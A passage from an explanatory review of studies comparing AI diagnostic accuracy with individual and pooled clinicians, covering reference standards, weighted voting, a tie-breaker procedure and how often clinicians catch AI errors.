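*Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites an analysis of 83 studies in which language models from a few years ago were right 52.1% of the time, about as often as physicians overall but much less often than expert physicians. More recent models have been more accurate than individual physicians in several comparisons.

In the best known of these, a preprint titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two other physicians scored the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing who had written them. At triage, when the least information was available, o1's list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one for 65.8% of patients, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. By the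 time of admission, o1's lead over the better physician had narrowed from 11 percentage points to four. The version that *Science* published in 2026 has similar figures, with o1 at 67% in early cases and physicians at about 50% to 55%, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*.

These results compare o1 with each physician separately, but a merged list from both physicians might have done better than either physician's alone. If the two physicians' misses at triage were independent, at least one of them would have listed the diagnosis for about 76% of patients, a higher share than o1's. If the weaker physician missed every patient that the stronger one missed, merging would have added nothing to the stronger one's 54.4%. A merged list would also be longer, which would give the physicians an advantage in a comparison with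 o1's list.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models alongside Doctorina, a medical AI product whose maker employs most of the research team. The AI systems and eight physicians in Poland questioned simulated patients in 150 invented primary-care cases. Doctorina's first diagnosis was right in 82.0% of cases, Kimi K3's in 78.7%, Claude Opus 5's in 74.0%, GPT-5.6-sol's in 70.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 66.7%. The physicians averaged 57.0%.

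All five systems beat the average physician, but the study can't show whether any would beat a pooled group. Sixty cases had an answer from only one physician and the other 90 had answers from two, too few for a majority vote. If pooling improved accuracy as much as it did for groups of nine in Barnett's data when each member gave one diagnosis, groups of nine Polish physicians would reach about 77%, ahead of three of the systems and behind two.

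That estimate could easily be too high. Barnett's users all read the same written case, while each physician in Poland chose which questions to ask and may have missed different facts. The physicians were also right in only 36.7% of the 15 most complex cases, compared with 80% for Doctorina, and a vote in those cases might reinforce a common mistake.

Some researchers have begun testing panels made up entirely of language models. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had models play different specialists, give separate opinions and then revise a joint report. GPT-5.6-Sol scored best and reached agreement in the fewest rounds. They did not compare the models with a panel of human doctors, and they warn against treating consensus as a measure of quality. Of the models in these studies, GPT-5.1 is the newest to have been compared with pooled clinicians, and its successors are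 stronger.

### When a panel decides what is right

The psychiatric result may be biased against the AI. Lenz's reference standard came from three senior psychiatrists, who rated each film separately and then discussed it until they agreed, which took about three hours per film. They were more careful than the clinicians they judged, but they belonged to the same profession. If psychiatrists tend to read a certain manner as a symptom, the panel and the clinicians will probably both do so, and an AI that reads it differently will be marked wrong even if it is right.

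This problem favours pools even more than it favours individual clinicians. Pooling does not remove the habits that clinicians share, so a larger pool comes closer to the profession's typical opinion. A panel of experts is another sample of that opinion, so the pool and the panel can agree closely while both are wrong.

*Utilizing a digital swarm intelligence platform to improve consensus among radiologists* (2021) shows how much the choice of reference standard can matter. It compares an AI and the majority vote of five trainee radiologists with two standards, one clinical and one radiological. Agreement is measured by kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The AI scored 0.10 and the trainees 0.07 against the clinical standard, but 0.15 and 0.32 against the radiological standard. The margins of error are wide, but the second comparison alone would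 make the trainees look far better than the AI.

#### Voting and discussion give different standards

A panel can set the standard by voting, or by discussing each disagreement until its members agree, which researchers call adjudication. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded the images separately for damage from diabetes and then adjudicated every disagreement. They agreed that 210 of the 1,813 images clear enough to grade showed at least moderate disease. Their majority vote before the discussion had missed 25 of these.

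If the researchers had used the vote as the reference standard, the specialists' vote would have been perfect by definition, and an AI that spotted the disease in those 25 images would have been marked wrong on all of them. Discussion took much more time than voting, but it helped because one specialist could point out a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that the others had overlooked, or explain that a mark was only dust on the lens.

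A separate group of three ophthalmologists also graded the images, and Krause and colleagues compared both them and an AI with the adjudicated standard.

| Who graded the images | Diseased images missed (of 210) | False alarms (of 1,603) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 34 | 31 | 96.4% |
| AI | 6 | 123 | 92.9% |

The group was more accurate, partly because the researchers had set the AI to miss as little disease as possible. The AI found 28 more diseased images than the group but raised 92 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed case is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a needless referral. Individually, the ophthalmologists caught only about 75% of the diseased images, compared with 83.8% for their majority and 97.1% for the AI.

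Adjudication makes a panel more careful, but it can't correct a mistake that all the members share and never think to discuss. Some studies use weaker standards. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* describes a national screening programme in which specialists did not adjudicate every image. When the AI and the local grader gave an unadjudicated image the same grade, the study treated that grade as correct. Any mistake they shared on these images therefore counted as correct, although shared mistakes are the ones a human check on the AI most needs to catch.

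Readers often can't tell how good a reference standard is. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets for testing AI on eye images. One person had labelled 29 of them, two people 43, and three or more people 41. For the other 54, the number of graders was not stated. The choice of expert can also change the result. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that experts often disagreed with one another more than AI models differed from the experts' consensus.

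The mole study and the survival study avoid this problem because they checked answers against tissue samples and dates of death, which don't depend on what most doctors think. The AI was more accurate than the group in the mole study and equally accurate in the survival study. Groups of practising clinicians beat the AI most clearly in psychiatry and on retinal images, but in both cases the correct answers were set by panels. Those results may still be correct, but they are weaker evidence.

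### What favours each side

An AI is hardest to outperform when one image contains nearly everything relevant and developers have tens of thousands of labelled examples, as with moles. General-purpose language models do less well with some images. *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging* compared physicians with GPT models at judging from scans how far the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The physicians were correct in 58% to 61% of cases, and the models in 34% to 48%. A pool of physicians would probably also have been more accurate than the models.

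Clinicians have an advantage when they know something the AI doesn't. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* found that the physician's first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis for 109 of 120 patients, while ChatGPT-5.2, working from structured notes and chest X-rays, matched it for 78. This advantage can disappear once the AI has the missing facts, as the survival model's improvement with blood results suggests. It is also limited to clinicians who have met the patient, because colleagues who vote on a written summary know no more about the patient than an AI that reads the same summary.

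Some unusual cases can favour the group of clinicians, and others the AI. If the disease is rare, a vote may reject the right answer, as it did with the unfamiliar ECG pattern. Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports on a comparison of four models with 78 clinicians on 50 real children's cases, half involving rare diseases. The models' advantage was largest for the rare diseases, where the odds that o1-preview's top five diagnoses included the right one were about six times the clinicians' odds.

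A patient with a common disease can also be unusual for the AI, for example because the clinic uses a type of camera that wasn't used for the training images. Clinicians may do better with such patients, but none of these studies tested a pool on them. A pool also isn't reliable on every case that is difficult for AI. In Nkansah's study, all five AI systems got the same eight cases wrong, and in seven of those every physician who answered was wrong too.

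The AI's accuracy matters most when it approaches the highest accuracy that a group of clinicians of any size could reach. At least 39 clinicians rated each psychiatric interview, so their group accuracy of 77% was probably close to that limit. GPT-5.1 scored five points lower. A model that exceeded the limit would be more accurate than any number of such clinicians, but they could still be right about some of the cases it got wrong, which is why Zöller and colleagues pooled doctors with models.

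## Do clinicians and AI make different mistakes, so that combining them beats both?

A clinician and an AI can correct each other's errors only if they go wrong on different cases. When they do, each can improve on the other's answers, even if one is clearly more accurate overall. Zöller and colleagues tested whether this happens with physicians and language models by merging their lists of diagnoses on a computer.

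The researchers used cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, the online platform behind Barnett's study of pooled physicians. They excluded cases with images, which some of the models couldn't process, and kept 2,133 written ones. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers to these cases, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. About 59% of the 3,669 physicians were residents, who are still in training, and 37% were senior doctors. Five models read the same cases and listed five diagnoses for each: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B. Neither group had access to the other's answers, so the two sets of judgments were independent.

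### Turning free text into a weighted vote

The researchers matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, the catalogue of medical terms that Kurvers and colleagues had used. A strict comparison of words matched 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. The earlier software discarded the rest. This time, a language model trained on medical text turned each remaining phrase and each catalogue entry into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the software chose the entry with the closest numbers. For instance, it matched "HIV disease" to "HIV infection".

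The researchers also ran this second method on phrases that the strict comparison had already matched, and it chose the same entry 99.4% of the time. Those were the easy phrases, though, so it probably makes more mistakes on phrases that the strict comparison couldn't match.

Next came the weights. The software multiplied each diagnosis's points under the 1/rank rule by the weight of whoever wrote the list. Every member of a group began with a weight of 1. After each training case, a member who had been right gained

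weight gained = share of the group that was wrong.

In a group of three physicians and an AI, the AI gains 0.75 if it is right when all three physicians are wrong. If all four are right, nobody gains anything. Members therefore earn weight mainly by being right when the others are wrong, which is the quality a combination needs.

The researchers gave each model its own weight but gave all physicians the same one, because many physicians had answered few or none of the training cases. They learned the weights on a fifth of the cases, measured accuracy on the other four fifths, and repeated this with many different splits. Weighted groups usually did better than unweighted ones, but unweighted groups of physicians and models generally beat individual physicians and individual models.

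### What each side added

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and all five combined outperformed 85% of physicians. Even so, adding a single physician's list improved every model, and accuracy kept rising as more physicians joined. The weakest model gained the most and the strongest the least.

Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models also made the group more accurate. Adding the weakest model still tended to help slightly, although it was less accurate than the average physician. In a separate analysis, medical students combined with models outperformed both individual physicians and groups of physicians.

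To explain these gains, Zöller and colleagues looked at the cases in which a model's list left out the right diagnosis. They give ranges across the five models, and these are consistent only if the strongest model had the fewest omissions and physicians supplied the missing diagnosis for the smallest share of its omissions. The last four rows below are calculated from this. They compare how often physicians and the model both missed the diagnosis with how often both would have missed it if their misses were unrelated.

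| | Strongest model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| Model omits the right diagnosis | 34% of cases | 54% of cases |
| One physician supplies it | 30% of those | 38% of those |
| A group of five physicians supplies it | 55% of those | 65% of those |
| Model and one physician both miss it | 24% of all cases | 34% of all cases |
| The same, if misses were unrelated | 17% | 26% |
| Model and group of five both miss it | 15% of all cases | 19% of all cases |
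| The same, if misses were unrelated | 7% | 12% |

Clinicians and AI make different enough mistakes for combining them to be useful, but their mistakes overlap considerably. The strongest model and a group of five clinicians missed the same cases about twice as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. The group listed the right diagnosis in 78% of all cases but in only 55% of the cases the model missed, because many of those were also hard for people.

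Software engineers found the same thing in a 1986 experiment, which *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes. Twenty-seven independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

The group of five also corrected the models' misses more often than the models corrected the group's. The group supplied the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases each model missed. It missed the diagnosis itself in 22% of cases, and the AI supplied it in only 17% to 32% of those, depending on the model. A single physician looks weaker in this comparison partly because physicians could stop after one diagnosis, while the models always gave five.

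A merged list contains only diagnoses that a physician or the model proposed, so these figures limit how much merging can help. The strongest model's list contained the right diagnosis in 66% of cases. Adding one physician could raise that to 76% at most, and adding a group of five could raise it to 85% at most. The group alone reached 78%, so the model could add at most about seven points.

Listing a diagnosis is also a weak way of catching an error. When a model omitted the right diagnosis, the group of five ranked it first in only 27% to 36% of cases.

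The models' answers matched one another more often than they matched physicians' answers, and the difference was largest when both answers were wrong. When three models give the same wrong diagnosis, they look like three separate votes for it. A physician who is also wrong is more likely to name a different disease from the more than 83,000 disorders listed in SNOMED CT. The errors are therefore spread across different entries, while correct answers from physicians and models fall on the same one.

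Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in practice, partly because the platform's editors may leave out both very common and very rare conditions. None of the merged answers affected a real patient's care.

### How much should the AI's list count?

In the earlier example of a breathless patient, three doctors' lists gave embolism 2 points, pneumonia 1.5 and heart failure 1. Suppose we add a list from an AI with a weight of 1.5, which ranks pneumonia first and embolism second. This adds 1.5 points to pneumonia and 0.75 to embolism, so pneumonia now wins by 3 points to 2.75, although only one of the three doctors ranked it first.

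With a weight of 1, the AI would only have tied the two diagnoses at 2.5 points each, and with any smaller weight embolism would have stayed first. If all three doctors had ranked embolism first and pneumonia second, the AI would have needed a weight above 3 to overturn their ranking.

The change is an improvement if the patient has pneumonia, because the AI has corrected the doctors' pooled answer. But if the patient has an embolism, the pooled answer was right and the AI's error overrode it.

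The effect of the weight is easiest to see with a yes-or-no question. Suppose three clinicians have a weight of 1 each:

| Weight of the AI | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | The clinicians' majority always wins, so the AI changes nothing |
| Between 1 and 3 | The AI settles every two-to-one split, but three clinicians who agree overrule it |
| Above 3 | The AI's answer always wins, so the clinicians change nothing |

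Each side can correct the other only in the middle row. The weight affects accuracy, but it also determines whether the clinicians can stop the AI. A hospital might overlook this if it treats the weight as a technical setting for a computer to tune.

### How similar do the two sides have to be?

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out when it helps to combine a person's judgments with a machine's. They showed 145 people and five image-recognition programs pictures of everyday things such as boats, bears and ovens, distorted by varying amounts of noise. They estimated the correlation between the underlying scores that produced different judges' answers. It was about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs, but only about 0.4 between a person and a program.

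Their formula for the best possible pair needs three numbers. Let h and m measure how well the human and the machine separate right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning guesswork, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the machine is the stronger of the two and both scores vary equally, the formula for the pair's strength s can be rearranged as

s² = m² + (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²).

The last term is what the human adds. It is zero when h = ρm, because the human's answer then adds no information to the machine's. With a correlation of 0.4, this happens when the human is 40% as strong as the machine. If the human is weaker still, the formula gives a gain only by treating their opinion as evidence for the opposite answer, which no clinic would do. So in practice, the weaker side helps only if h/m is greater than ρ.

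Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 92.1% of the time and has a correlation of 0.4 with the clinicians.

| Clinician's accuracy | Accuracy of clinician and AI combined |
|---|---|
| 71% | 92.1% |
| 80% | 92.6% |
| 87% | 93.8% |
| 92% | 95.5% |

A clinician who is right 71% of the time adds nothing to the AI's accuracy, and one who is right 80% of the time adds half a percentage point. A second AI that is as accurate as the first, and has a correlation of 0.7 with it, would bring the pair to 93.7%. A clinician has to be right about 87% of the time to add more than the second AI would.

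Steyvers and colleagues use that stricter comparison, counting a human and a machine as complementary only if together they beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. Across 320 comparisons, they found that the human and the machine had to perform at fairly similar levels to meet this standard. The low correlation between people and programs allowed a larger gap in performance, but the gap would still have been limited even if the correlation had been zero.

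The formula also assumes that the clinician and the AI both report how sure they are. If they give only a yes or no and disagree, there is no majority, and always following the more accurate of the two is no better than using that one alone. On the noisiest pictures, human–machine pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the researchers combined only their answers. Adding both sides' confidence and a record of their typical mistakes raised this to 74.8%.

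Ranked lists carry some of the same information as reported confidence. If a model ranks pneumonia first and embolism second, and a physician names only embolism, then embolism ranks first in the combined list as long as the model's weight is below 2. This helps explain how combining one physician with one model could outperform either alone in Zöller's study, even though neither reported confidence. The models in that study were also close to the physicians in accuracy, and the formula predicts the largest gains when accuracy is similar.

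### Why do people with AI advice so often do worse?

Most experiments on combining people with AI have had disappointing results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI alone.

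The average covers two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%.

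These results are weaker evidence about pooling than they seem, because in more than 95% of the systems a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The analysis also excluded simulations, so a study like Zöller's, which merges answers on a computer, would not have qualified. A person can lose accuracy by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. A fixed rule doesn't make those case-by-case choices, although it can still give the wrong side too much weight. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the tie-breaker procedure directly with giving people AI advice, and finds that keeping the judgments independent is more accurate.

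The effect of unequal ability carries over, because it doesn't depend on who makes the final decision. With the hotel reviews, people's ability was only about a fifth of the AI's on the scale in Steyvers's formula. If the correlation was about 0.4, no sensible pooling rule would have helped either.

Advice also has an advantage over a fixed vote because people can learn where an AI tends to fail. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that in most of them, participants were not told whether their decisions were right. Results were somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. The researchers call the evidence tentative because few experiments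 had deliberately varied the feedback.

### Do stronger models still gain from physicians?

Zöller's five models date from 2023 and early 2024, when models and physicians were unusually well matched. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, the 83-study analysis mentioned earlier, found expert physicians 15.8 percentage points ahead of models from that period, and non-experts about level with them. Many of the studies had a high risk of bias, but their overall results fit a period when physicians and models could each add something to the other's diagnoses.

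Comparing Zöller's models gives a rough idea of what happens as models improve. In about 35% of all cases, five physicians supplied a diagnosis that the weakest model had omitted, compared with about 19% for the strongest model. For a single physician, the figure fell from about 21% to 10%. Stronger models omitted fewer diagnoses, and physicians supplied a smaller share of those omitted. Five models of one generation are weak evidence for a trend, but one would expect this trend if the remaining errors are increasingly on cases that are hard for everyone.

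*Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* summarises a 2025 study by Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues, the closest thing to a replication with a stronger model. The researchers gave o1 and four other models 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, and o1 did best. Resident physicians wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses for the same cases. When the models received the residents' pooled lists, they ranked the right diagnosis first more often and were also more likely to include it at all. A single resident's list sometimes helped the models and sometimes made them less accurate.

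That result supports using several physicians rather than one, since one physician's blind spots can mislead a model that would otherwise have been right. However, the study did not test merging independent answers, because the models were given the residents' lists before answering again, and models often adopt a clinician's suggestions. It also had only 35 cases, so each one shifts accuracy by almost three percentage points. Still, the study suggests that the residents' lists contained useful information that the models had missed.

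Contemporary Pediatrics reports that in the comparison on real children's cases, accuracy peaked at 94.3% when models had more clinical information and were used alongside human experts. Because the information and the expert involvement changed at the same time, the figure doesn't show how much the experts contributed.

*Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* reports that models and physicians often disagreed about the journal's picture quiz, and takes this as a sign that they reason differently. But if an AI is right 90% of the time and physicians 50%, they must disagree on at least 40% of cases, even if the AI is right on every case the physicians get right. Whether adding physicians helps depends on how often they are right when they disagree with the AI. At least one model was right in 96.3% of the quiz cases, so physicians could add little to a panel of models,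 provided that someone could tell which model to believe.

The newest models in these studies are much more accurate than individual physicians. In Zöller's data, the strongest model's list contained the right diagnosis about 15 percentage points more often than the average physician's. Nkansah and colleagues compared the medical system Doctorina with each of eight physicians on the cases that physician had answered. Doctorina's first diagnosis was right more often than every physician's, by 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. Physicians could have corrected only one of the eight cases that all five AI systems got wrong, though a larger group of physicians might have corrected more.

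Studies of people using AI advice support the same conclusion. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to them. A 2026 meta-analysis cited by Amoei and colleagues found that teams of clinicians and language models did not reliably beat the better of the two working alone.

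None of these studies repeats Zöller's experiment with a model from 2026. One physician's list probably adds little to the best current models on written cases, and may make their answers worse if it gets too much weight. A pool of several physicians is more likely to help, because pooling raises the clinicians' accuracy and brings it closer to the model's. The pool will also do better if the physicians have information about the patient that the model wasn't given.

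A model's average accuracy doesn't show how well it complements clinicians. Amoei and colleagues warn that an update can make a model more accurate overall but less useful in combination with clinicians, if its remaining errors are on cases that clinicians also get wrong. Weights that a hospital learned with the old model could then be wrong for the new one.

Better models also make it harder for clinicians to overrule the AI in a merged answer. Suppose each clinician is right 70% of the time, everyone's errors are unrelated, and each vote has the weight log(p/(1 − p)) that Wolf and colleagues used, where p is the voter's accuracy. Three clinicians who agree can overrule an AI that is right 90% of the time, but not one that is right more than about 93% of the time. For five clinicians who agree, the limit is about 98.6%. If the clinicians tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is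 weaker evidence and these limits should be lower.

This is the right way to maximise accuracy, but it leaves nobody to stop the AI's remaining errors. A hospital that wants clinicians to act as a check would do better to keep their answer separate from the AI's.

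## Does calling a second clinician when the first disagrees with the AI catch its errors?

A hospital can keep clinicians' answers separate from the AI's without asking several clinicians to judge every case. In the tie-breaker procedure, which Berger and colleagues call the hybrid confirmation tree, one clinician and the AI each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second clinician judges the case and decides, so every final answer is one that at least one clinician gave.

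Calling a second clinician when the first disagrees with the AI usually leads to more accurate decisions than a single clinician makes. But it catches fewer of the AI's errors than one clinician who never sees the AI's answer.

### Accuracy and cost

Write p for the chance that a clinician is right and a for the chance that the AI is right, and suppose that nobody's errors are related to anyone else's. The final answer can be right in three ways:

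- The first clinician and the AI are both right, which has probability pa.
- The first clinician is right, the AI is wrong and the second clinician is right, which has probability p(1 − a)p.
- The first clinician is wrong, the AI is right and the second clinician is right, which has probability (1 − p)ap.

These add up to

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

This is the formula for a majority vote of three in which the AI has one vote. Two clinicians who are both right outvote the AI, and the AI's vote decides the outcome when only one of them is right. Replacing a with p gives the formula for a vote of three clinicians, so the procedure is more accurate than that vote whenever the AI is more accurate than a clinician.

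The first clinician judges every case and the second judges only the disagreements, so

clinicians per case = 1 + p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a.

If clinicians are right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, the procedure's accuracy is 0.5625 + 0.375 × 0.85 = 0.881, and it needs 1 + 0.1125 + 0.2125 = 1.33 clinicians per case on average. A majority vote of three clinicians is right 84.4% of the time and needs an average of 2.38 clinicians per case, even if the third answers only when the first two disagree. The procedure therefore uses 44% fewer clinician judgments. Berger and colleagues found reductions of 28% to 44% in their six datasets.

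The procedure also beats the AI alone in this example. It does so as long as

a/(1 − a) < (p/(1 − p))²,

which means that two clinicians who agree are better evidence than the AI. For clinicians who are right 75% of the time, the limit is an AI that is right 90% of the time. Above that, the AI is more accurate alone, as the mole-reading program was.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

If each clinician is independently right 75% of the time, the result depends on whether the AI is right. When it is, the final answer is wrong only if both clinicians are wrong, so it is right 1 − 0.25² = 94% of the time. When the AI is wrong, both clinicians have to be right to correct it, so they catch 0.75² = 56% of its errors.

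| Who decides | Right where the AI is right | Error-catching rate | Overall accuracy | Clinicians per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| One clinician, without the AI | 75% | 75% | 75.0% | 1 |
| Tie-breaker procedure | 94% | 56% | 88.1% | 1.33 |
| Majority of three clinicians, without the AI | 84% | 84% | 84.4% | 2.38 |

Adding a second clinician in this way makes the check weaker than relying on one clinician who ignores the AI. That clinician catches the AI's error by being right, but under the procedure the AI's wrong answer stands if either of two clinicians agrees with it.

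In 1,000 cases, this AI makes 150 errors. Calling a second clinician when the first disagrees with the AI catches 84 of them, and the clinicians' majority vote catches 127. But the vote also replaces 133 of the AI's 850 right answers with wrong ones, while the second-clinician procedure replaces 53. The vote is the better choice only if missing an AI error does nearly twice as much harm as overruling a right answer.

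### Errors that nobody else looks at

If the first clinician makes the same mistake as the AI, the two answers match and no second clinician sees the case. In the example, this happens with a quarter of the AI's errors. The hospital would find them only by auditing cases where the clinician and the AI agreed.

The share is larger when clinicians and the AI find the same cases hard. Berger and colleagues model this by having the second clinician and the AI sometimes copy the first clinician's answer, to represent the effect of shared training or misleading cases. Suppose the clinicians and the AI are as accurate as before, but kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.4 between clinicians and 0.2 between the first clinician and the AI.

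| | Errors unrelated | Errors partly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy of the tie-breaker procedure | 88.1% | 81.9% |
| Accuracy of three clinicians' majority | 84.4% | 78.4% |
| AI errors that the first clinician also makes | 25% | 47% |
| Error-catching rate of the tie-breaker procedure | 56% | 45% |
| Error-catching rate of three clinicians' majority | 84% | 62% |

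When errors are partly shared, the procedure is less accurate than the AI but more accurate than the vote. Berger and colleagues found the same order in all six datasets. Almost half of the AI's errors never reach a second clinician because the first one agrees with the AI.

On real scans, too, clinicians and AI missed the same cases more often than chance would predict. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI products on 3,902 head scans from a Swedish emergency hospital to look for bleeding inside the skull. The best product missed 17 of the 176 bleeds. The first radiologist to read each scan, typically a trainee, missed 24 of the 176. The first radiologists missed seven of the 17 bleeds that the best product missed, compared with about two expected if their misses had been unrelated to the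 AI's.

Under the tie-breaker procedure, nobody else would have looked at those seven scans. The hospital has a second radiologist review every scan within a few days, and that review found five of the seven. The real overlap may be larger, because the researchers did not re-examine scans that both radiologists and all three products had called clear.

#### Missed disease is harder to correct than false alarms

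Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, simulated this procedure with 6,904 retinal photographs. Three specialists had independently read each photograph for three diseases. The procedure needed only 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when two specialists read first and the third settled disagreements. The number of AI errors the specialists corrected depended on the disease, on which two specialists took part and, most of all, on the type of error.

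| Disease | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 64–94% of 358 | 3–30% of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 90–97% of 72 | 46–54% of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | nearly all of 492 | 0 or 1 of 2 |

To correct a false alarm, both specialists have to recognize that the eye is healthy, which is usually easy. Misses are harder to correct because both have to spot disease that the AI overlooked, and such disease is often subtle. The specialists also varied widely in how often they reported macular degeneration, from 7.8% to 17.4% of photographs. A pair that includes someone who rarely reports the disease will correct few of the AI's misses.

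An overall error-catching rate can hide a lower rate for missed disease. For diabetic retinopathy, the specialists corrected at least 75% of the AI's 109 errors, but about half of the disease it missed still went undetected. The true correction rates may be lower because the same three specialists helped set the reference standard. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

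### Is it better than giving the first clinician advice?

*Beyond AI advice*, which comes from mostly the same researchers as the original study of the procedure, compares the procedure with using AI as an advisor. It uses ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four are medical. Two of these cover skin cancer, and two cover growths seen during colonoscopies, one with expert endoscopists and one with less experienced ones. The non-medical datasets include fake hotel reviews, manipulated videos and predictions of criminal rearrest.

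The researchers simulated the procedure by combining the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case without advice. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than people who had received advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

In the medical datasets, accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the less experienced endoscopists, 2.2 for the experts, and 3.3 and 4.7 for the two groups of dermatologists. The 4.7-point gain comes from only 24 images, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 12.1. The procedure called a second clinician in 20% to 35% of the medical cases, so a hospital would pay for up to about a third more readings to gain a few points of accuracy.

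Explaining the AI's advice did not remove the difference. In one of the skin cancer datasets, dermatologists who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer, and the procedure was still about three points more accurate. The procedure did worse than explained advice in three of 16 comparisons, all with hotel reviews. People could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so adding a second person helped little.

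The procedure outperformed people with advice only when the AI was right, giving the right answer 10.4 percentage points more often than they did. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was right 11.9 points less often than people with advice and 17.2 points less often than people without it. Average accuracy still improved because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The difference arises when the first person and the AI disagree:

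| Outcome of a disagreement | People with advice | Tie-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, and the final answer follows it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, and the final answer rejects it | 80% | 47% |

In these experiments, an advised person was a better check on the AI than the tie-breaker procedure, but the procedure's decisions were more accurate. The 80% may be too optimistic for a clinic. In several of the experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and someone who has already chosen an answer may be reluctant to change it. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first has not yet chosen an answer, and a wrong recommendation can mislead even experts, as it did the experienced mammogram readers mentioned earlier.

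#### Telling good advice from bad

*Beyond AI advice* explains both results with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here, people have to tell right advice from wrong advice, and saying yes means adopting advice that contradicts their own answer. Write H for the share of right advice that they adopt and F for the share of wrong advice that they adopt. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, their accuracy is

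pa + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)aH.

Setting H to p and F to 1 − p turns this into the formula for the tie-breaker procedure, because a tie-breaker agrees with the AI when it is right by solving the case correctly (probability p) and when it is wrong by getting the case wrong (probability 1 − p). The comparison therefore depends on whether people can judge the AI's advice better than a colleague can judge the case.

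The theory converts each share into a z-score, which is 0 for 50%, negative for smaller shares and positive for larger ones. Two numbers then describe how people handle advice:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The first measures how well they distinguish right advice from wrong, with 0 meaning not at all. The second is positive if they tend to reject advice and negative if they tend to accept it.

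The average rates for people with advice are H = 34% and F = 20%, which give d′ = 0.43 and c = 0.63. These people can hardly tell good advice from bad, and they reject most of both. For tie-breakers, the rates are H = 71% and F = 53%, which give d′ = 0.48 and c = −0.31. These figures are rough because they average over very different tasks, but they suggest that tie-breakers separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones only slightly better than advised people do. The larger difference is that tie-breakers side with the AI far more often, which improves accuracy when the AI is usually right but lets more of its errors through.

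In the worked example, a clinician who handled advice like the average person in these experiments would be right 80.0% of the time and catch 60% of the AI's errors. The tie-breaker procedure is right 88.1% of the time and catches 56% of the errors. To match the procedure's accuracy without leaning towards or against advice, the clinician would need a d′ of 1.35, about three times the average.

### Choosing which errors to make

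Raising or lowering the AI's threshold also changes which errors the whole procedure makes. Berger and colleagues describe the two extremes. If the threshold is so low that the AI calls every mole malignant, the final answer is "malignant" whenever either clinician says so. If it is so high that the AI calls no mole malignant, the final answer is "malignant" only when both clinicians say so.

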